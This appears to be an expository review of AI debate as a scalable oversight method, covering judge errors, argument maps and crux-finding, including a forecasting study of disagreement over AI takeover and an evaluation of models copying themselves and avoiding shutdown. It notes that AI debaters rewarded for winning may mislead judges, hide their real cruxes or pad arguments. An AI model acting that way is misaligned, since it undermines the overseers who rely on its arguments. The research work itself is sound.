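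A judge that reports a critic's objection has answered whether the critic objects, not whether the solution is correct. If it then simply believes the critic, it can do no better than the critic. In both pairings where checking collapsed, the critic was also about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, so it had little to add. Because the two problems occurred together, the experiment can't show which one made debate useless there. The rates also cover only correct verdicts, and those for the programming tasks come from a sample of transcripts.

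On the logic puzzles, the judges' mistakes mostly came from adopting the proposer's framing of the problem. In OpenAI's 2019 physics debates, honest debaters lost in a similar way when they accepted a misleading breakdown of the question and attacked only the details.

A debate may also gradually move away from its question. Researchers call this **problem drift** when it happens among several models discussing a problem to reach a better answer. Debates before a judge could drift too if each reply addresses only the previous one.

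Experiments on debate length provide only indirect evidence. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one-round and three-round debates. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the whole debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that the accuracy of a weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Drift away from the question could explain this fall, but so could a weak model's difficulty with long transcripts, or honest debaters who keep choosing poor quotations. None of these comparisons measured whether the later rounds were still about the question.

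### A verdict either way

In nearly all of these experiments, the judge had to favour one of two answers. Reporting a probability instead of a bare choice gives the judge more room, but it still doesn't reveal whether the question was clear. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Under this rule, a judge does best on average by reporting an honest probability.

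Suppose the question has two readings, r₁ and r₂, and the judge isn't sure which one the answer key uses. The honest probability for answer A is then

P(A) = P(r₁)P(A | r₁) + P(r₂)P(A | r₂).

If the judge is certain that A is right on the first reading of the question and wrong on the second, and thinks the first reading is 60% likely, the judge reports 0.6. A judge who understands the question but is only 60% sure of the facts also reports 0.6. The first judge needs the question clarified and the second needs more evidence, but whoever receives the verdicts can't tell which is needed.

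Michael and colleagues hope that when debate fails, a judge who can report uncertainty will be left undecided instead of confidently wrong. A developer could then discard uncertain verdicts. When Khan and colleagues dropped verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%. Discarding uncertain verdicts during training would avoid some bad rewards. It would also remove questions the judge noticed were ambiguous, but keep those where the judge confidently adopted the wrong reading.

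Model judges may be too willing to take a side. In tests on the No-Consensus benchmark, a 2025 collection of questions on which people are divided, models were more willing to take a side when judging than when giving their own answers. A debate makes this tendency harder to notice because the judge has already been told that there are two sides and that one should win.

### What an answer key hides

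An experimenter with an answer key can measure how often a judge reaches the right answer, but not how often the judge decided the right question. Suppose a judge addresses the intended question in 80% of debates and gets 90% of those right. In the remaining 20%, the judge decides a neighbouring question, and the resulting verdict matches the key half the time. Measured accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

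The judge decided the wrong question in a fifth of the debates, but half of those verdicts were still scored as correct. The teams in the error analyses above read only incorrect verdicts, so they could not have found such cases.

Filtering out ambiguous questions hides the failure further and still leaves some ambiguity. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed, yet their debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable 10% of the time and as probably or definitely wrong another 3%. From this, they estimated that even an ideal judge would choose the official answer only about 92.5% of the time.

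Computer-run tests can have the same fault. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates about programming tasks from the BigCodeBench collection, the transcripts revealed tests that didn't match the written instructions, so a program could follow the instructions and still fail. Debaters arguing about what a task means may therefore be identifying a fault in the tests, and an experimenter who counts every departure from the test results as an error will miss it.

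Experimenters still have good reasons to use questions with an answer key. Carro and colleagues point out that the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs often have no objective answer, and a change of opinion on such a topic wouldn't show that anyone's judgement had improved. But requiring an answer key also excludes motions like "AI will be bad for workers", where the winner can depend on how the motion is read.

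An experiment could test for this failure and still keep an answer key. Each question would have two readings with opposite answers. The experimenter would know both answers and tell the judge which reading to use. In half the debates, both sides would argue about that reading. In the other half, one side would argue about the other reading without saying so. If accuracy were lower in the mismatched debates, the experimenter could attribute the drop to the mismatch. None of the experiments described in this section varied whether both sides argued about the same reading. The closest precedent is the 2018 pixel game, in which Irving and colleagues varied whether the liar had to commit to a digit in advance.

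Michael and colleagues told their judges to choose whichever answer the question's writer had marked as correct, so part of the task was guessing what the writer had in mind. Outside an experiment, there is usually no answer key, and debaters would have to already know why the user is asking, infer it or ask. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters gather this information before committing to an answer, but warn that a debater could also use the conversation to talk the judge into a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests.

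## Argument maps: writing down which claim each reason supports

Debaters don't always make clear which claim each reply attacks, so someone reading the transcript has to work it out. An **argument map** is a diagram that puts each claim in its own box, with lines showing which other claims it supports or opposes. Anyone mapping Alice and Bob's debate has to decide where to attach Bob's claim about the number of jobs.

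### Building a map

In a chapter of *Studies in Critical Thinking*, edited by Blair (2021), Martin Davies, Ashley Barnett and Tim van Gelder explain how they teach students to map an argument. Students number the separate claims in a text and cut the filler. Then they identify the point of the passage, called the main contention, and put it at the top of the map. Each box on the map holds one complete sentence that could be true or false. "Socrates is a man but he is not famous" needs two boxes, because the first half is true and the second is false. Students leave words like "because" and "therefore" out of the boxes, since the lines between boxes already show which claims support which.

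The reasons go below the contention. Often several claims, which mappers call **co-premises**, support a conclusion only in combination, so they are grouped as a single reason. "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" are two claims, but together they make one reason to think that Socrates is mortal. If a student draws them as two reasons, the map implies that either would support the conclusion even if the other were false. Twardy (2004), in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that this was the most common mistake in a mapping course at the University of Melbourne. Experts also struggle with the distinction, which can be hard to apply to real arguments, as Yu notes in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*.

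An argument map attaches each objection to the exact claim it attacks, or to the step from a reason to its conclusion. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who argues that the lawn is wet, so it rained. One could object that the lawn isn't wet, which denies the premise, or that the sprinkler ran overnight, which accepts the premise but denies that it shows there was rain. Logicians call the second kind of objection an **undercut**.

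Mappers write unstated premises in square brackets. With these added, Alice and Bob's debate looks like this.

| Box | Claim | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will be bad for workers. | Main contention |
| 2 | AI will make jobs worse. | Alice's reason for 1 |
| 3 | [Anything that makes jobs worse is bad for workers.] | Co-premise of 2 |
| 4 | AI will not reduce the number of jobs. | Bob's objection to 1 |
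| 5 | [Nothing is bad for workers unless it reduces the number of jobs.] | Co-premise of 4 |

Boxes 2 and 4 contain what Alice and Bob said, and both can be true. If they are, AI is making jobs worse without reducing their number, so boxes 3 and 5 can't both be true. Alice and Bob disagree about what counts as bad for workers, and neither has defended a view on that.

A careless mapper can also create a conflation. Davies and his co-authors tell students to combine claims that make the same point. In their example, a letter writer says you can play with dogs and you can't play with cats, and they treat this as one claim because both halves are about playing. But if you can play with both, the first half is true and the second is false. By the same reasoning, a mapper could merge "jobs will get worse" with "there will be fewer jobs" because both are about harm to workers. It would be safer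 to merge two claims only when neither could be true without the other.

### Starting from a question

Kunz and Rittel's 1970 issue-based information system (IBIS) starts from a question instead of a contention. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Horst Rittel and his colleagues at Berkeley devised it for "wicked problems", which have better and worse solutions but no single right one. An IBIS map contains questions, ideas, and arguments for and against each idea, and every idea must answer a written question.

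Suppose the question on the map is "Will AI reduce the number of jobs?" Bob answers no. Alice's claim that jobs will get worse doesn't answer the question, so the mapper can't enter it as an answer. If she offers it as an argument for "yes", she has to explain how worse jobs lead to fewer jobs. Otherwise the mapper writes a second question, "Will AI make jobs worse?", and the judge can see that Bob hasn't answered it. The map records what Roberts calls the question under discussion.

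Jeff Conklin turned IBIS into Dialogue Mapping, a way of running meetings. *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, from his CogNexus Institute, describes a facilitator who adds each comment to a map on a shared screen. People can speak in any order, and someone who thinks the facilitator has misunderstood can object at once. The facilitator also has to translate remarks like "That's not the issue!" into the map, usually by working out which question the speaker thinks the group should answer. In a debate, such a remark may be the first sign that the two sides have misidentified their disagreement.

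According to CogNexus, groups with a map repeat themselves less and notice when they wander off topic. That would help with drift in long debates, but CogNexus promotes the method and is drawing on its experience of meetings, not an experiment. Writing down the question also helps only if the question is clear. Alice and Bob could both put their claims under "Will AI be bad for workers?" and the map would look orderly even if they understood the question differently.

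### Two checks for a missing premise

Van Gelder's software company, Austhink, taught two checks for finding unstated premises. Twardy credits both to Neil Thomason, a colleague at Melbourne.

1. The **Rabbit Rule**, as Austhink's *The Rabbit Rule* (2006) defines it, requires every significant word, phrase or concept in the conclusion to appear in one of the premises too. A conjurer can't pull a rabbit out of a hat unless somebody has put it there.
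2. The **Holding Hands Rule**, from Austhink's *Holding Hands* (2006), requires every significant term in a premise to appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason.

An argument that obeys both rules uses every significant term at least twice. Austhink calls this combined test *No Danglers*. An argument can obey the first rule and still break the second. The premises "Socrates is a man" and "all elephants are mortal" together contain both terms of the conclusion "Socrates is mortal", but "man" and "elephants" each appear only once.

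Now take the argument "Jobs will get worse, so AI will reduce employment". The conclusion contains "AI" and "reduce employment", and the premise contains neither. The speaker presumably means that AI will make jobs worse, and adding this to the premise takes care of "AI". But "reduce employment" still appears only in the conclusion, which breaks the Rabbit Rule, and "make jobs worse" appears only in the premise, which breaks the Holding Hands Rule. The argument needs a co-premise that contains both:

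1. AI will make jobs worse.
2. [Anything that makes jobs worse reduces employment.]
3. So AI will reduce employment.

The conclusion now follows, and the judge can see that it depends on the second line. Autor and Thompson's example of inventory clerks is evidence against that line, at least for pay, because automation lowered the clerks' wages while their employment rose. A speaker who had conflated the two claims would not have noticed that the argument needed this premise.

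Austhink says that the rules give strong clues about the missing premise, but the mapper still has to think of a sentence that makes sense in context. A more modest version would be "If AI makes jobs worse, so many people will quit that employment falls", which the inventory clerks don't refute. Twardy found that students usually made the hidden premise too strong. When they mapped arguments about cognitive bias, for example, they often wrote "People see what they expect", which describes delusion. Bob has an incentive to make the same mistake when he fills in Alice's premises, because a stronger premise is easier to attack, so Alice should write the missing premise herself, or at least approve it.

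Bob may be better at noticing that something is missing, though. Twardy's students all knew the Rabbit Rule but kept breaking it for half the semester, probably because they filled in the missing premises in their heads without noticing. They could easily spot the same mistake in someone else's map. A person who thinks of "worse jobs" and "fewer jobs" as much the same may count them as one term and conclude that the argument is complete.

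### A word with two meanings

The checks can't detect equivocation. Twardy illustrates this with an old joke: a crust of bread is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a juicy steak, so a crust of bread is better than a juicy steak. Every term appears twice. The same thing can happen in an argument about jobs:

1. AI will make employment worse.
2. When employment gets worse, fewer people have jobs.
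3. So, because of AI, fewer people will have jobs.

This argument passes both checks. But the first line is plausible if "employment" means working conditions, and the second is plausible if the word means the number of people in work. The checks could even encourage equivocation, because a debater whose terms don't match can use one vague word for both claims much more easily than they can defend a new premise.

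Chalmers's numbering solves the problem if the mapper uses it before applying the checks. Employment-1 is working conditions, and employment-2 is the number of people in work. The first line is about employment-1 and the second about employment-2, so each term appears only once and the argument breaks the Holding Hands Rule. To repair it, the debater has to claim that worse working conditions reduce the number of people in work, which is the premise missing from the earlier argument.

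This step is still necessary when an argument is translated into formal logic. In *ReviewScore* (2025), which looks for misinformed comments in peer reviews, a language model lists an argument's stated and unstated premises and translates them into logical formulas. A program called a SAT solver then checks whether the conclusion follows, because models working alone often produced invalid arguments. The solver makes no logical mistakes, but it checks only the formulas, so if the model uses the same symbol for "employment" in both lines, the argument will pass.

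### What mapping courses improve

Most of the evidence on argument maps comes from university courses. Researchers usually report an effect size, which is the improvement in test scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary.

Twardy taught about 135 first-year students, who took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the beginning and end of the semester. They improved by 0.72 standard deviations, compared with about 0.34 over a typical first year at university. Van Gelder, who had developed the course, had achieved gains of about 0.8. Twardy was new to the material, so the gains didn't depend entirely on Van Gelder's enthusiasm, but there was no control group.

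Álvarez Ortiz (2007) pooled the results of many studies in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, a master's thesis that van Gelder supervised. Students improved more in critical thinking courses than in philosophy courses, and much more still in courses with a lot of mapping practice. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, van Gelder (2015) combined 26 before-and-after studies of mapping courses and found an average gain of about 0.7, or 0.85 for the 15 most intensive ones. For comparison, he cited a gain of 0.11 from just spending a semester at university, taken from the thesis, and 0.34 from critical thinking courses in general, taken from another review. He noted that nobody had yet run a large randomised trial.

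The best of these studies had a control group but didn't assign students at random. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 first-year students who took a 12-week mapping seminar at Princeton with 56 who didn't. The seminar students improved by an average of 2.6 questions on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, and the others by 0.5. The effect size was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar students had started with somewhat lower scores, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. They also spent more than five hours a week on problem sets and received individual feedback, while the control students had no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from the maps.

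Measured gains also depend on the test. In earlier research that used both tests, mapping students gained only a third as much on the law school questions as on the California test. Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, concludes that most critical thinking tests fall short of the usual standards of measurement, and that even the reliable ones may measure little more than intelligence or careful reading.

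A judge also needs to be able to find the claim that two sides disagree about, and these tests don't measure that skill. In a typical question on the California test, Susan and Andrew both eat out when Mark is late for dinner, and the test-taker has to work out what must be true. Someone can be very good at such questions and still not notice that Alice and Bob are defending compatible claims. The essays that Cullen and colleagues collected are a closer measure of the skill. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar compared 15 of their essays with 44 from a lecture course. The seminar students scored 0.87 standard deviations higher overall and 0.97 higher on understanding the arguments. Finding where two sides disagree requires understanding each side's argument, but that isn't enough. To measure whether people can find the disagreement, a researcher would have to show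 them a dispute and ask which claim one side accepts and the other rejects.

### Maps drawn by language models

Twardy says that mapping a few paragraphs properly by hand takes about half an hour, so people are unlikely to map a whole debate that way. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that makes the maps with language models, including GPT-5. It finds the claims, picks out the main conclusion, and looks for the premises that support or attack it. Then it repeats the search for each of those premises.

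Pirozelli and colleagues first tried the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook, averaging about 330 characters each. It found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. About 80% of the claims it identified matched the textbook's, and it found about 73% of the textbook's claims. When at least two claims matched, it connected them correctly in 81% of cases. It most often departed from the textbook by merging sentences that the textbook had kept separate. The researchers consider many of these mergers harmless because the sentences meant the same thing, but a judge worried about conflation would want to check each one.

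Results on longer texts were much worse. On student essays, the system scored 33 out of 100 for identifying claims and 0.4 for linking them, while an older system trained for such tasks scored 85 and 56. A claim counted as correct only if it covered exactly the words the human annotators had marked, so a claim that began one word too early was wrong, and so was every link to it. But even when the researchers gave the system the correct claims, its score for links rose only to 23. On medical abstracts, the system scored 52 for links when given the claims, compared with 40 for the older system, which had to find the claims itself. The maps also varied considerably from one run to the next, so two judges could receive different maps of the same debate.

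Models seem to do better when they map their own reasoning. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 explain its answers to puzzles as argument maps. After improving the instructions over several rounds, they found structural faults in only 5 of 180 maps. The task was easier because the model didn't have to work out what anyone else meant. The result suggests that AI debaters could submit their own arguments as maps. An opponent could then challenge a box that contains two claims, which is easier than challenging a third party's summary.

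*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could pick the more faithful of two reconstructions of an argument. A human expert judged its choices correct 89% of the time. A faithful reconstruction of an ambiguous argument may still be ambiguous.

### Do readers judge better with a map?

Cullen and Sharma's *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study* suggests one reason to expect that they would. People are bad at extracting arguments from prose, so they fall back on rules of thumb that are prone to bias.

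Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 204 people to read an AI's reasoning as either argument maps or prose. Each person answered 15 puzzles, read the AI's reasoning for each, and could then change their answer. The AI defended a wrong answer on five of the puzzles. On verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a set of clues, people who saw maps followed the wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often than people who read prose. The difference was 20 points on the hard puzzles, and maps gave no benefit on the easy ones.

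Part of this may have been general distrust. Maps reduced trust in wrong reasoning more among people who said they enjoy thinking hard than among others, but also made these people more likely to reject correct reasoning. Across right and wrong reasoning combined, people who saw maps of the hard verbal puzzles made appropriate decisions 5.7 points more often, which could be chance. On visual puzzles, maps made people 23 points worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. People also preferred whichever format helped them less, so judges' preferences are a poor guide for a developer choosing between maps and text.

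The readers in this experiment were in the position of a judge in a consultancy, with one AI and no opponent. Wang and colleagues produced the text versions from the maps and added headings and bullet points, so both groups received the same separated claims and the experiment measured the effect of the layout. If maps help mainly because somebody has to separate the claims first, a plain numbered list might help a debate judge just as much.

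Maps could also give debaters a new way to mislead. Davies and his co-authors hope that a map will direct attention to the strongest reason instead of the number of reasons. But *How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions* (2018) reports experiments in which the number of arguments in a diagram influenced readers' decisions, even when the boxes contained real arguments. A debater could therefore gain an advantage by spreading one reason over five boxes. To prevent this, co-premises should stay grouped and restatements should share a box.

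Even a map that both sides accept may not capture everything they disagree about. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system in which experts and language models work on a shared argument structure. It reports from a study of four experts that similar structures can accompany very different ways of reasoning. Vera and Tom could agree on every box in a map of the night bus dispute and still vote differently.

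## Finding the claim on which a disagreement turns

A full map of the night bus dispute might have thirty boxes, and Vera and Tom might disagree about ten of them. Settling most of those ten would not change either councillor's vote. A **crux** is a subquestion on which the parties differ and whose answer would change a party's conclusion. By this definition, the supply of drivers is a crux and the passenger count is not. The solvency of the bus company is not a crux either, because both councillors would drop the bus if the company went bankrupt, but neither expects it to.

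### Double crux

Duncan Sabien's *Double crux* (2017) describes a way for two people to find such a claim together. The method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. A **double crux** is a claim that is a crux for both people, meaning each would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it.

1. Two people find something they disagree about.
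2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a particular case, preferably an action. "Should the town support public transport?" becomes "Should the council renew the night bus contract in March?" This removes many verbal disputes.
3. Each asks what would make them give up their view. They compare answers and look for a claim on both lists.
4. They test the claim by imagining it settled each way. If Vera pictures a town with no drivers to hire and finds that she would still renew the contract, the supply of drivers isn't her crux.
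5. They argue about the double crux instead of the original question. If that dispute depends on something else, they repeat the process.

The fourth step guards against misidentified disagreement, but only as well as people can predict their own reactions. Some pairs have no double crux. If Vera's vote depends on road safety and Tom's on recruitment, they have to settle two questions instead of one.

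The method assumes that both people want to find out who is right. An AI debater rewarded for winning has a reason to say that nothing would change its conclusion, or to name only cruxes it expects to win on.

### Two ways to score a question

Sabien's definition asks whether a person would switch sides, but people often hold a view with some probability and move only part of the way. **Value of information** measures how much uncertainty a person expects to lose by learning the answer to a question. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as

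VOI = H(p) − [q H(p₁) + (1 − q) H(p₀)].

Here p is the person's probability for the main claim and q is their probability that the answer to the subquestion is yes. After a yes, their probability for the main claim becomes p₁, and after a no it becomes p₀. H measures uncertainty in bits:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

Suppose the main claim is that the night bus will still be running in two years, and the subquestion is whether the town can hire enough drivers.

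| | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The town can hire enough drivers | 90% | 10% |
| The bus survives if it can | 90% | 90% |
| The bus survives if it can't | 10% | 10% |
| The bus survives, overall | 82% | 18% |

Vera's uncertainty is H(0.82), or 0.68 bits. Once she knows about the drivers, her estimate will be either 90% or 10%, and her uncertainty will be 0.47 bits in both cases. The question is therefore worth 0.21 bits to her, and the same calculation gives 0.21 bits for Tom. Asking about the passenger count is worth nothing if the answer would not change their estimates.

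A question can have little value even if one possible answer would be decisive. If Vera gives bankruptcy a 1% chance, and bankruptcy would certainly end the bus, the question of whether it will happen is worth only 0.025 bits to her, because the answer will almost certainly change her forecast very little.

**Value of discrimination** measures how much two people expect the gap between them to narrow once they know the answer. In percentage points, it is the present gap minus the average gap afterwards. Vera and Tom are 64 points apart now. They will agree whether the answer is yes or no, so the value is 64 points. Usually the gap after a yes differs from the gap after a no, so the average depends on how likely a yes is, and the two people may disagree about that. The study described below uses the geometric mean of their odds. Vera's odds on finding drivers are 9 to 1 and Tom's are 1 to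 9, so the mean is even odds.

This measure shows why a crux has to be in dispute. Each person's current estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after each of the two possible answers, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If both people use the same weights, the average gap between their estimates after learning the answer can't be smaller than the gap today. So if Vera and Tom agree on the odds of each answer, they may both learn a great deal from it, but they can't expect it to narrow their disagreement. The average gap may even widen, in which case the value of discrimination is negative.

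### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the cruxes in a dispute about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people concerned about AI worked with 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and two were domain experts. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

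The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts, nearly all about events before 2030, and also asked for four longer forecasts.

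The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress.

A survey at the end makes it unlikely that misunderstanding between the two sides was the main cause of a gap this large. Everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the concerned participants' account of the sceptical case closely matched what the sceptics wrote: extinction needs many things to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, and the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. The sceptics also described the concerned case well, but a reader of the institute's summary noticed that they left out the first argument on the concerned group's own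 list, that *survival* needs many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument without seeing what it depends on.

### What the best crux would do

The strongest crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with a pair who had the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael.

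| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by 5.35%. That percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which multiplies the difference between two people's probabilities by the difference between their log odds. A plain weighted average of the two gaps is 21.67 points, a reduction of about 4.5%, so nearly all of the disagreement remains on either measure.

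If evaluators find the abilities, the gap between how worried Yael and Blake are widens. It narrows only if they find nothing, because Yael then becomes less worried while Blake's level of worry hardly changes.

Part of the explanation is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because today's estimate has to equal the average of all the estimates the sceptic might hold later. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that 2030 may be too early to learn much about 2100, and that there may be better questions.

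The question of whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 had no value to the median member of either group. Two people could spend weeks debating AI's effect on the economy without getting any closer to their disagreement about extinction. This result is a good reason to separate disputes about extinction from disputes about employment, as *Why They Disagree* (2025) does.

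A question can also fail even when its topic is important. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means to them, such as resources and self-preservation. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this by 2030 had no value for the median participant in either group. One participant thought such a demonstration would not be very difficult, and another expected more papers of this kind anyway. A third said the answer depended heavily on who decided what counted. The METR question was on much the same topic and did best. Saying that "power-seeking is the crux" therefore identifies only a topic, and whether anyone's view changes can depend on which claim within it is chosen.

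For each group, the most valuable question about events before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would ignore this. Settling the question would, in expectation, widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

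In other cases, participants agreed that a question was important but disagreed about what the answer would mean. One such question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to produce this growth would be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control it. Both views had supporters in each group. Debating how fast the economy will grow would not address this disagreement, which is about the link between growth and danger.

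The study was small, and many of its rankings could change by chance, although the top few questions kept their ranks when the researchers resampled the participants. The researchers had also picked people who disagreed strongly, so the lack of change in their views doesn't show how a typical forecaster would respond to the same arguments. But failing to change an opponent's mind seems normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their intellectual opponents. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar reported that the studies had shown a collaborator's intuition and their own to be right under different conditions.

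### Which catastrophe, and by when?

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
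| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of them in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

The concerned group's estimate is more than 160 times the sceptics' in the top row, less than five times theirs in the second, and a third higher in the last. The groups would have looked close to agreement if asked only whether AI would eventually do humanity great harm. They differed much more about how soon it would happen and whether anyone would survive. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

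Similar totals can hide differences. A concerned participant and a sceptic who both say 35% might have different disasters in mind, in which case their agreement would be what Naess called pseudo-agreement.

Even the carefully defined top row leaves out outcomes that many people would call catastrophes. In the comments on the institute's summary, a reader estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. In most of the others, AI systems would seize control permanently, but the economy would boom and a reasonable number of people would survive. The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether it had been met. As a check, they had asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The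 medians were 32% and 1%, so the gap didn't depend on whether a few people survived, though it could still depend on other parts of the definition.

### Can language models find cruxes?

Dai and colleagues tested eight language models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and wrote a yes-or-no question that should be settled within a particular 30-day window. Another model later worked out the answer and the time at which it became known. The score depends on how far the betting odds moved. If p is the market's average probability in the 24 hours before that time and p′ its average in the 24 hours after, the score in bits is

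p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

A single score can't show how the market would have reacted to the opposite answer. But if market prices are right on average, and the movement is due to the answer, the average score over many questions equals the value of information.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits, which is what a market produces by moving once from 50% to about 57%. Because markets move anyway, picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, equivalent to a single move from 50% to 55%. Picking the best moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, but the other five models didn't. Scores correlated closely with general ability across the eight models, so newer ones may do better.

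The wording of a crux can matter a great deal. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, the market question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest *and charge* one. When the police arrested two men, the market moved sharply, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. Prosecutors brought charges four days later, after traders had already reacted, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

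Software that compares the meaning of texts rated these two questions as nearly identical. In general, when two models wrote very similar questions that both contained a number, the numbers differed 84% of the time. Among very similar questions of all kinds, about a quarter of pairs received opposite answers, so anyone who merged such questions as paraphrases would be conflating claims.

However, a debate judge should be careful with these scores. DeepSeek's question scored badly largely because its answer came late, and timing matters less to a judge who reads all the evidence at once. Other news can also move a market at the same time as an answer.

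### Predicting where the arguments will differ

CruxBench tests whether models can find events that change other people's beliefs. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked whether a model can predict where its own forecasts will disagree with one another. If it can, a developer could easily choose which point to debate before anybody writes an argument.

The researchers used 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. For each game, GPT-5.4-nano wrote nine separate forecasts with reasons. A model then compared every pair of forecasts and extracted the factual questions on which the two took different sides. Separately, the model had listed in advance the cruxes it expected, based on the scouting reports behind the forecasts.

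The two lists are hard to compare because the same crux can be worded in many ways. Reber and colleagues took 25 cruxes from each list and used a smaller model to score how likely each pair was to be equivalent, meaning that settling one would settle the other. They grouped similar cruxes into clusters, about 20 per game on average, and calculated the share of clusters that contained cruxes from both lists.

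A low share might only mean that many cruxes were alone in their clusters, since a cluster of one can't contain both kinds. The researchers therefore kept the clusters as they were, shuffled the labels "predicted" and "real" among the 50 cruxes, and counted again. With 25 of each label, a cluster of c cruxes contains both kinds with probability

1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. That is zero for a single crux, 51% for a pair and 77% for a group of three. Averaging over the clusters gives the overlap to expect from shuffled labels.

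For the basketball games, the real overlap was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For the Metaculus questions, it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9%. The shuffled figure is the overlap expected if the predicted and real cruxes came from the same pool. This is a demanding standard, which a model that anticipated its disagreements very well would come close to. The gap means that the two lists differ systematically, but not that the model would have done better by naming questions at random.

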